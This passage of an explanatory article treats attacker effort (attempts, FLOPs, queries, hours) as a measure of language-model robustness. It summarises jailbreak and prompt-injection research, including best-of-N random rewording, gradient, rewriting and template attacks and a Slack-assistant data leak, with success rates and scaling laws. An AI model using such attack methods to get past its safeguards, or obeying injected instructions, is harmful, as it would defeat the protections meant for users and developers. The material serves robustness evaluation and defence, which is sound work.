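# Attacker Effort as a Measure of AI Robustness, and How It Scales with Compute

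## Why measure the attacker's effort and not only how often attacks succeed?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps working as its developers intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers studied it first in image-recognition programs and then in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They usually report it as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful requests or test inputs on which an attack works within a stated budget. Another measure is attacker effort, meaning the attempts, time, computation or money an attacker uses before causing a failure. Cryptographers and bank-vault testers used such measures long before attacks on chatbots began.

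### Attacks and threat models

Attacks take a few basic forms. An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong, often because of a change too small for a person to notice. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (OpenAI, January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out that invisible changes to a picture still fooled image classifiers, even though classifiers had outperformed people for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

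In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the model will read while working for someone else. PromptArmor showed in 2024 that a message posted in a public Slack channel could get Slack's AI assistant to leak confidential data from private channels. Attacks like this matter more as models take on work such as browsing, sending email and running code, because a fooled model can then take actions as well as produce text.

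Whether a model counts as broken depends on who is attacking it and with what, so careful work begins with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, can see and is allowed to change. In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, a model answers a question using a web page. The attacker wants the model to output the single word "COMPROMISED", and may add instructions to the page but not change the existing text.

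The effort an attack takes depends heavily on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and can use them to calculate which change to an input will move the output furthest in the desired direction. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. However, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that an input developed using an open model's weights sometimes also works against a different model whose weights the attacker can't access.

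### What a pass rate misses

To compute the attack success rate (ASR) as described in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), the tester runs an attack once on each of a list of forbidden requests, scores each success 1 and each failure 0, and takes the average. Thirty successes on 200 requests give an ASR of 15 percent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this figure depends on which family of attacks the tester used and what the tester counted as a success. It is not always obvious what should count. Zaremba and colleagues found that human graders often could not agree whether an answer about, say, plagiarizing academic work gave real help or only general information.

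A deeper problem with a fixed list of test prompts is that attackers don't have to stick to it. Suppose a model fails on one in every 10,000 phrasings of a forbidden request. A tester who draws 1,000 phrasings at random has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures and reporting an attack success rate of zero. Someone who draws 50,000 will almost certainly find a failure, and can then reuse it. Real attackers also look at each refusal and adjust, rather than drawing at random.

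The success rate measured in a test can be far lower than what a person trying to get through would achieve. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense, on 12 recently published defenses. Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The original figures may well have been accurate, but only for the prompts in those tests.

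Adversarial training, the best-performing defense when Zaremba and colleagues wrote, takes the worst input seriously from the start. The developer trains the model on inputs that an attack has just found to fool it. Ordinary training looks for the model that does best on average:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer to it, and $D$ the distribution from which such pairs come. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer $f(x)$ gets further from $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the pairs, and $\min_f$ means that training adjusts the model to make this average as small as it can. Adversarial training, which Zaremba and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues (2018), puts an opponent inside the average:

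$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),\,y)\,\Big]$$

$T$ is a set of transformations that don't change the right answer. For a photograph of a cat, $T$ might contain every change to the pixels too faint to see. For a request that a model should refuse, it would contain every rewording, translation or disguise under which the model should still refuse. The term $\max_{t\in T}$ picks the most damaging transformation for each input, and the average is taken over these worst cases. Refusing a thousand variants of a request therefore doesn't improve the model's score if another variant gets through.

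For a large network, nobody can compute that maximum exactly. Developers run an attack for a limited number of steps and train on the worst input it finds, so the protection they get depends on how hard they searched. The method takes a lot of computation because every round of training includes a round of attacking. Zaremba and colleagues consider it a more fundamental drawback that the developer has to know $T$ in advance. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but no one can list all the ways to disguise a request in English, let alone in every language and code. Developers therefore train against known attacks while attackers find new ones, a pattern that resembles "whack-a-mole". They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of the field's record, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

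### Effort as a measure when there is no proof

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of no complete method for building a large system without flaws.

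Asking whether a language model can be broken is uninformative because the answer hardly varies. Zaremba and colleagues note that jailbreaks were known for all the top models, so the answer doesn't help a buyer decide which model to trust or a developer judge whether last month's fix did any good. The time or money it takes to find a break does vary, and it can go up.

Ehghaghi and colleagues give an example in which two models are each asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. The first complies immediately, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100 percent, although the second took the attacker ten times as much effort. With a budget of one attempt, the first has an ASR of 100 percent and the second has an ASR of zero. Both sets of results are correct, but each shows only one point on the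 curve of ASR against budget, and the evaluator's choice of budget determines which point is reported.

Testers should report ASR at several budgets, which comes close to measuring effort but ignores that some attempts take more compute than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had received no safety training at that stage. All three succeeded on every request within ten steps. But the average compute they needed to succeed on half of the requests ranged from about 9 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) per request to about 59 trillion. Counting attempts can also mislead when each attempt takes the same compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) points out that two attackers with similar success on a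 first try may need very different numbers of tries to succeed on 90 percent of requests.

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers and need not aim for perfection. This seems right for an attacker who is after money, but it is less reassuring when a single success could do great harm and somebody would pay almost anything for it.

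### Ciphers, safes and the cost to break

Cryptography has the cleanest measure of attacker effort. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security strength* as a number expressing how many operations it takes to break a cipher. A strength of 80 bits means roughly 2<sup>80</sup> operations, or about a million billion billion, and each additional bit doubles the work. NIST no longer considers 80 bits enough because computers have become faster, even though the cipher itself is no weaker.

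Saltzer and Schroeder called the attacker's effort the "work factor", a term they took from people who analyze physical security. They used a password to show how much it depends on the attacker's equipment. There are 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possible passwords of four letters. A person typing one every ten seconds at a terminal would need 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A computer that tests a million per second needs less than half a second. The number of attempts is the same in both cases, which is a reason to convert attempts into time or money before treating a large number of them as reassuring.

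They also warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Many protections have no list of keys to try, so the attacker looks for a programming error instead, and it is very hard to estimate how long that search will take. A neural network is closer to this case than to the password. Nobody can calculate how many inputs an attacker will have to try, so the number has to be measured by experiment.

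Safes and vault doors are rated by how long testers need to break in. ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004) sets four classes by net working time: 15 minutes for Class M, 30 minutes for Class 1, one hour for Class 2 and two hours for Class 3. The ratings assume a specific threat model, in which testers may use hand tools, electric tools and cutting torches, but not explosives or a thermal lance. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) also uses time in its rating names. According to the dealer Safe & Vault Store, the number in TL-15 or TL-30 is the minutes of net working time for which the safe must resist tools. Buyers understand that the safe can eventually be opened, so they match the minutes to how soon somebody will answer the alarm.

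Minutes alone are a crude measure of effort. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a European trade association's review of more than 50 burglary standards, describes an American standard for cash machines with two levels, both rated at 15 minutes. The higher level is at least four times as secure, because the testers get a different list of tools. A minute with a screwdriver is also not equivalent to a minute with a heavy machine that may set off the alarm.

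The European standard for safes puts different tools on one scale by weighting them. In the 2012 text, republished as Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), each tool has a coefficient and a fixed "basic value". The coefficient, in units per minute, reflects how much the tool's noise or smoke would raise the risk of detection. The basic value reflects the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. Five minutes with a tool of coefficient 10 and basic value 20 would come to 70 units. The lowest grade of safe has to withstand 30 units before testers gain complete access, and the highest 1,350. Ehghaghi and colleagues count FLOPs for much the same reason, to make unlike tools comparable.

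Safe-testing laboratories usually get in several times faster than a burglar would, according to ESSA, because the testers practice constantly, study the drawings beforehand and get more than one try. A safe's rating therefore tends to understate how long a burglar would need. Tests of AI defenses have often erred in the other direction, overstating how hard the defenses are to break. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke defenses that had looked almost unbreakable in their designers' own tests.

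Stuart Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring the security of ordinary software in money. His "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability in a system. It therefore depends on the attacker who can break the system most cheaply, not on a typical attacker. He reasoned that if nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, as long as the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That condition often fails for language models, because a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain, can be reused for many requests once it has been found.

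Schechter also proposed a way to estimate the cost to break a product. A firm offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability in its product and repairs each one until the reports stop. At that point the cost to break is at least the reward, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would have claimed it. For a rival's product, the firm can buy a working exploit, and the price it pays is an upper limit. The lower limit is less reliable because it assumes that capable people try to find flaws and that repairs hold. Still, the approach has the merit of being based on real attackers instead of omnipotent adversaries, who Schechter noted don't break into systems.

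### Two questions about AI systems

The first step for AI is to find out how many attempts, hours or dollars a motivated person now needs to make a deployed model fail. Researchers have been timing human attackers since at least 2022, and others have counted queries or estimated the dollar cost of searching for an attack.

It is harder to tell how the effort changes as both sides spend more. Developers can pay for larger models, more adversarial training, or more inference-time compute, which is the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Attackers can pay for longer searches and better tools. Zaremba and colleagues studied this by measuring an attack's chance of success while separately varying the attacker's resources and the defending model's reasoning. If doubling the developer's spending more than doubles the attacker's cost, a developer with enough money can make attacks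 too expensive for most attackers. If it raises the attacker's cost only slightly, the developer falls further behind with each round of spending, even though attacks become more expensive. The comparison also depends on how often each side has to pay. A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, and it applies to every attacker, but longer reasoning adds a cost to each query, including the great majority from people who aren't attacking.

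## How is attacker effort defined and calculated?

Attacker effort is a random quantity, so describing it fully requires a curve rather than a single number. The same attack on the same model can succeed on the third attempt one day and on the thirtieth the next, because most attacks involve random choices and language models usually generate text partly at random. Effort also varies by request, and a model that complies with one immediately may comply with another only after much more effort.

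### The risk curve

Let $T$ be the cost at which an attack first succeeds, in attempts, hours, dollars or FLOPs. The risk curve $R(c)$ is the chance that an attacker has succeeded by the time they have spent $c$:

$$R(c)=\Pr(T\le c)$$

An ASR is the height of this curve at one budget. To measure effort, a tester picks a level of risk $\tau$, such as 50 percent, and finds the smallest budget at which the curve reaches it. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to comparing optimization programs, recommends fixing the target because testers can then compare results as ratios. A model that takes 400 queries to break requires ten times as much effort as one that takes 40, whereas a fall in ASR from 20 to 10 percent doesn't show how much extra work an attacker must do.

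The mean cost is the area between the curve and its ceiling of 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\int_0^\infty \big(1-R(c)\big)\,dc$$

The mean number of attempts depends heavily on the hardest requests. If the attack always fails on one request in a hundred, the mean is infinite, even if half of the requests take only two attempts.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to AI agents. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans per harmful task, with up to ten conversational turns per plan, and $T$ was the number of the first plan that worked. The paper summarizes the result by the area under the risk curve up to the tenth plan. The area is larger when successes come early, so it can distinguish models with the same final ASR.

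They also use the hazard, the chance that the next plan works given that all the earlier ones failed. Returns to further searching can fall quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one iterative attack got 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 at the first step, and the yield had dropped sharply by the third. The easy requests succeed first and leave the attacker with the hard ones, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model becomes more resistant as the attack continues.

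### When the search stops early

Testers rarely continue every search until it succeeds. If a search stops at a limit $L$ without success, the effort required is censored, meaning the tester knows only that it exceeds $L$. Suppose a tester runs ten searches of up to 100 attempts each, and three succeed, after 10, 20 and 30 attempts. The average over the successes is 20 attempts. Counting each failure as 100 attempts raises the average to 76, but this is only a lower bound on the true mean, which could be infinite.

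When searches stop at different points, Talokar and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, where patients leave a trial at different times. At each cost, the method counts only the searches still running. Suppose two of ten searches succeed on the first attempt, the tester cancels four for lack of money, and one of the remaining four succeeds on the second attempt. Three successes in ten would give a risk of 30 percent. Kaplan–Meier instead multiplies the share of running searches that failed at each attempt, 8/10 and 3/4, which gives 60 percent survival and a risk of 40 percent.

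This works only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on how close the attack was to succeeding. A tester who cancels the searches that look hopeless will overestimate the risk. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by using a limit that can depend on the prompt but, for a given prompt, is independent of how many samples a failure would take.

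A search that finds nothing is also much stronger evidence of safety if it tried everything in its range than if it ran out of time. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a program that searches systematically through a model's likely replies. It timed out on 41 percent of searches for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model, and on 70 percent for the 8-billion version. Searches of the smaller model timed out more often because it had more candidate words to check at each step and longer refusals, not because it was safer.

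### Counting the arithmetic

Ehghaghi and colleagues start their FLOP counts from a standard approximation for the cost of a forward pass, in which a model processes text without learning from it:

$$C_{\text{fwd}}\approx 2NL$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words the model processes. The factor of 2 comes from each parameter being used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward pass over 100 tokens takes 1.4 trillion FLOPs (1.4 TFLOPs). A backward pass, which calculates how changes to the input would affect the output, takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

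They then price one step of three attacks. The cheapest, JailBroken, picks a ready-made template at random and puts the request into it. Its cost is one reply from the target model $M$ plus one call to a judge $J$, a separate model that decides whether the reply is harmful:

$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J$$

The second attack, PAIR, uses another language model $A$ to rewrite the request after each failure, which adds $2N_AL_A$. The third, GCG, needs the target's weights. At each step it calculates a gradient, uses it to propose changes to the prompt, and runs 128 candidates through the target:

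$$c_{\text{gradient}}=(128+3)\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{opt}}+2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J$$

The 3 covers the backward pass and some overhead. With a 100-token prompt and a 250-token reply, testing the candidates takes about 50 times as much computation as writing the reply.

Each point on the risk-compute curve corresponds to a limit of $\lambda$ attack steps, and shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within that limit and the average compute used per request. An attack stops using compute on a request once it succeeds. "Compute to $\tau$ risk", written $C_{@\tau}$, is the average compute at the smallest $\lambda$ for which the share of successes reaches $\tau$.

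This is close to a quantile of $T$, but not identical. Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs, and an attacker breaks one of four requests at step 1, another at step 3 and a third at step 5, but never breaks the fourth. Risk reaches 50 percent at step 3, when the attacker has used 10 TFLOPs on the first request and 30 on each of the others. $C_{@0.5}$ is the average, 25 TFLOPs. An attacker limited to 25 TFLOPs per request would have broken only the first.

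Their other summary, average efficiency, is the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the average compute at the final limit. It is useful when an attack never reaches 50 percent, which makes $C_{@0.5}$ infinite. The formula should give a unitless number between 0 and 1, the average height of the curve. But Ehghaghi and colleagues report it in units of risk per TFLOP, so $C_{@0.5}$ is safer to rely on.

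### What the FLOP counts showed

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two standard collections, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They limited each attack to ten steps. The table gives $C_{@0.5}$ on HarmBench in TFLOPs per request for nine of the models.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Templates |
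|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, preference optimization | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final stage | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, safety-trained | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

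From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but less than threefold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives strong protection against compute-intensive attacks but little against low-compute ones.

Much of this contrast comes from how compute is counted. By the $2NL$ rule, every pass through the 7-billion model takes 14 times as much compute as a pass through the 0.5-billion model, so the gradient attack would have needed far more compute even if the larger model had resisted no better. The template figures include a judge that uses about the same compute whatever the target's size. Ten replies of 320 tokens, the top of the reported range of averages, would take the smallest model only about 3 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 in the table. Without the judge,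 the template attack's compute would probably have risen at least 14-fold as well.

The success rates are easier to interpret. After ten steps, the gradient attack's ASR was 99 percent on the smallest model and 73 percent on the largest, so the largest model resisted it better. The template attack still succeeded almost every time, with its ASR falling only from 99 to 94 percent between the same two models. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, but a later section covers a much larger study of model size.

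All four versions of Tulu 3 have 8 billion parameters, so differences in the compute needed to run them don't distort the comparison. The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. It became easier to break after the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and easier still after the last, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The template attack's ASR after ten steps rose from 50 percent to 67 and then to 90. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the final stage's rewards gave refusals too little weight, but they didn't test either explanation.

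Safety training Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning against harmful requests raised the effort needed for the rewriting attack by 43 percent and for the template attack by 16 percent. But the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps rose from 36 to 67 percent. The training had used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings that people wouldn't write. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk on the safety-trained model also varied by subject, with about a fivefold difference between harassment and cybercrime.

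The model rankings were nearly identical on JailbreakBench, although the two collections share some requests. The ten-step limit is a bigger concern, because "Not reached" in the table is a censored effort value and ten steps is a very short search for a gradient attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* allowed the same kind of attack 250 steps.

### Cost per success and discounted success

A simpler measure divides the average amount spent per request by the success rate. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used it to test a defense that trains a model to reason about the whole conversation before each reply. If $\bar b$ is the average budget spent on each of $n$ requests, the attacker spends $n\bar b$ in total and gets $n\cdot\mathrm{ASR}$ successes, so

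$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{n\bar b}{n\cdot\mathrm{ASR}}=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

Dividing the defended model's effort per success by the undefended model's shows how many times more effort a success takes with the defense. Across seven attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the defense cut the average ASR from 74.9 to 14.5 percent and multiplied the effort per success by between 3.1 and 122. The 122 is based on about two successes in 120 requests, and a third would have lowered it to roughly 81. Miah and colleagues also count effort in conversational turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or search iterations for others, so only the ratios can be compared across attacks.

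Optimization researchers have used the same calculation for years under the name "average runtime". Hansen and colleagues explain it as the expected cost of restarting a search until it succeeds. With $p$ as the chance that a run succeeds, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of a successful run}]+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of a failed run}]$$

They warn that the result can depend heavily on when failed runs stop, and that one very hard problem can dominate the average. The interpretation also assumes that all runs have similar chances of success. This is often untrue of requests to a language model, since attacks may succeed immediately on some requests and never on others.

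*Beyond Attack Success Rate* keeps the success rate but takes something off for slow successes. A success after $K$ additional calls to the target, out of a maximum of $N$, scores

$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2$$

and a failure scores zero. The reason for the discount is that every call gives the deployed system another chance to notice the attack, whatever the call costs in FLOPs.

The discount is too small to change most rankings, because every success scores at least 0.8. If attacks succeed on 50 percent of requests against one model and 70 percent against another, the first ranks as more robust however many calls each success took. In the published results, the rewriting attack's score was exactly 0.8 times its ASR on all three models tested. Every success had received the full discount, so the score did not distinguish early successes from late ones. The maximum number of steps was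 20 for that attack and 250 for the gradient attack, so the same discount can represent very different numbers of calls.

### Two invented models

Suppose a tester makes up to ten attempts at each of ten requests, and each attempt counts as one unit of effort. Model A complies with six requests on the first attempt and refuses the other four all ten times. Model B complies with nine requests, on attempts 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and refuses the other all ten times.

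| Measure | Model A | Model B | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after ten attempts | 60% | 90% | A |
| Success rate discounted by steps | 60% | 85% | A |
| Cost per success, limit of ten | 7.7 | 6.4 | A |
| Cost per success, limit of five | 4.3 | 9.2 | B |
| Average cost to reach 50% risk | 1.0 | 4.6 | B |
| Average efficiency | 0.53 | 0.24 | B |

The models' ranking by attempts per success changes when the tester stops after five attempts on each request instead of ten, though neither model has changed. Most of the attempts recorded against A are the 40 made on four requests that never work. A real attacker would learn to give up. Someone who drops each request after one refusal makes ten attempts against A and gets six successes, or 1.7 attempts per success. The best such rule against B is to give up after eight attempts, which takes 6.2 attempts per success.

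Which model is safer depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs any one of the ten requests to succeed should target A. If the attacker needs a particular request to succeed and can make ten attempts, A has a 40 percent chance of stopping them and B only 10 percent. No single figure in the table covers both cases, which is a good reason to publish the whole risk curve along with the stopping rule.

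### What FLOPs, queries and hours leave out

A FLOP count doesn't change with the hardware, and a tester who knows the hardware can convert it into energy or money. But it measures only computation, so using a template adds only the computation for one reply from the target, even if somebody spent weeks inventing the template. The count also includes the target's computation, which an attacker using a commercial service doesn't perform. Outsiders usually can't calculate that part for closed models.

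A high FLOP count can even make a weak model look robust. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) reported how many FLOPs attacks used, two years before Ehghaghi and colleagues did. They tested attacks against a filter that blocks unnatural text. They chose a filter based on word frequencies, which takes little compute, over one that would require running a language model on every trial. They feared that with the language-model filter, models would look robust only because the attacks took so much compute to run.

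*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the number of queries they send to the target model. Outsiders can count queries even for closed models, and providers limit how fast customers can send them and suspend accounts that look abusive. Which attack looks stronger can depend on how many queries are allowed. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches a tree of rewritten prompts had a success rate of 60.5 percent after five queries, compared with 43.5 percent for an attack that makes random changes. After 100 queries, the random attack was ahead, at 96.0 percent to 91.5 percent.

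He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls leaves out the length of each exchange, its price and the work of writing templates by hand. Counting only calls to the target can also hide computation on the attacker's side. The attack that needed the fewest such calls, 3.9 per request on average, often called its own model several times before sending anything to the target.

Hours can include the human work that both other measures miss, such as reading replies and thinking of a new approach. They are a poor unit for automated attacks because the choice of processor and software can change the running time by orders of magnitude. The hours a person needs depend on their skill and their practice with similar models. Five people working two hours each do the same amount of labor as one person working ten, though they may finish sooner. Anyone reporting hours should therefore state how many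 people took part, what they already knew and whether the total includes time spent on failed methods.

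## How does an attacker's success grow with the number of attempts?

The simplest way to put more effort into an attack is to repeat it. An attacker can send a request thousands of times, perhaps with small random changes, without having the model's weights or any skill at rewriting. Testers can use simple mathematics to estimate from a hundred attempts how successful ten thousand would be.

### One request, many attempts

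Suppose every attempt at a request has the same chance $p$ of success, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 300. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, shrinking by a factor of about 0.37 with each further 100 attempts. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with a small probability $p$, the attacker needs about $0.7/p$ attempts for an even chance of success and about $3/p$ for a 95 percent chance. To make the attacker need ten times as many attempts, a developer must therefore cut $p$ to a tenth of its value.

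### Why the average falls more slowly

A test collection contains many requests, and $p$ varies between them. The failure rate for the whole collection is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over all its requests. A convenient way to describe the variation is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

$$\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

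The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more requests have a success chance close to zero. $\beta$ controls the shape near 1, and $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ only replaces $\beta$ with $\beta+N$, so the average is easy to work out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big]=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

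$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large $N$ the second ratio is close to $N^{-\alpha}$. The average failure rate therefore falls as a power of $N$, even though the failure rate for each request falls exponentially. If all values of $p$ are equally likely ($\alpha=\beta=1$), the average failure rate is exactly $1/(N+1)$.

This is because the requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$. Near zero, the share of requests below a given $p$ is proportional to $p^\alpha$, so the share below $1/N$ is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. The table compares two invented collections of requests. In both, a single attempt succeeds 9.1 percent of the time on average, but in the second, $p$ follows a Beta distribution with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$.

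| Attempts per request | ASR if all requests are equally hard | ASR if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.8% |

The average success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. In the second collection, each tenfold increase in attempts beyond the first 100 cuts the remaining failures by about 60 percent.

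### The power law in jailbreak data

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reported this kind of slow decline before anyone had explained it. The attack randomly changes the surface of a request, such as its capitalization, and tries again until the model gives a harmful answer. It was tested on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once without changes worked 0.6 percent of the time. The attack's success rate was 41 percent after 100 attempts and 78 percent after 10,000.

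At this scale, the judge's mistakes become a serious problem. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a false success on every request. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every apparent jailbreak by hand. But the search had already stopped at many of the false successes, so some of the measured curves level off at high $N$ when the true curves probably wouldn't.

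They fitted the results with

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and attack. When ASR is close to 1, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is nearly equal to the failure rate, so this is almost the same law as the one derived above, with $b$ in the role of $\alpha$. The value of $b$ was similar for many of the models they tested, while $a$ varied considerably.

The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a $b$ of about 0.28. With $b=0.3$, halving $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$, which is the same as taking the square root of the ASR, takes $2^{1/0.3}$, or about ten, times as many attempts. An attack that succeeds on 50 percent of requests after 100 attempts would therefore reach 71 percent after about 1,000, 84 percent after 10,000 and 92 percent after 100,000. Gaining the last eight points takes up to 90,000 more attempts on each request that is still unbroken, compared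 with at most 100 per request for the first 50 points.

A better attack often needs far fewer attempts. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a second jailbreaking method, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74 percent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

They also fitted the curve to only the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the ASR after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer relying on the forecasts.

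Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the law comes from. In the same jailbreak data, they found that the failure rate for each individual request fell exponentially, as the formula for a single request predicts. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average across requests follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of $p$ near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The Beta distribution is one example.

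The explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack broke that model on every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the decline in the average failure rate. The same reasoning applies to models solving mathematics problems by repeated attempts, where a few very hard problems slow the decline in the same way.

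### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate the distribution of difficulty from a short test and calculate the rest of the curve. However, if the tester estimates $p$ for each request as its share of successes and puts that into $1-(1-p)^N$, a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a $p$ of zero, and the tester will predict that it can never succeed.

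*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* avoids this by fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together, and extends the measured result from $n$ attempts to $N$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Across three attacks, two target models and two judges, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious approach. Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen ASR. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted number of attempts to reach 95 percent was 466, and the measured number was 484. The paper says a small $\alpha$ makes risk grow quickly with more attempts, but its formula implies the opposite.

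The ranking of attacks can change as attempts accumulate, as it did in He and colleagues' query counts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that used a trained model beat random text changes on the first attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and the trained model on 75 percent. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one combination of requests, attack, target and judge, so a developer can't measure them once and apply them to a new attack.

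### The dispute over the shape of the curve

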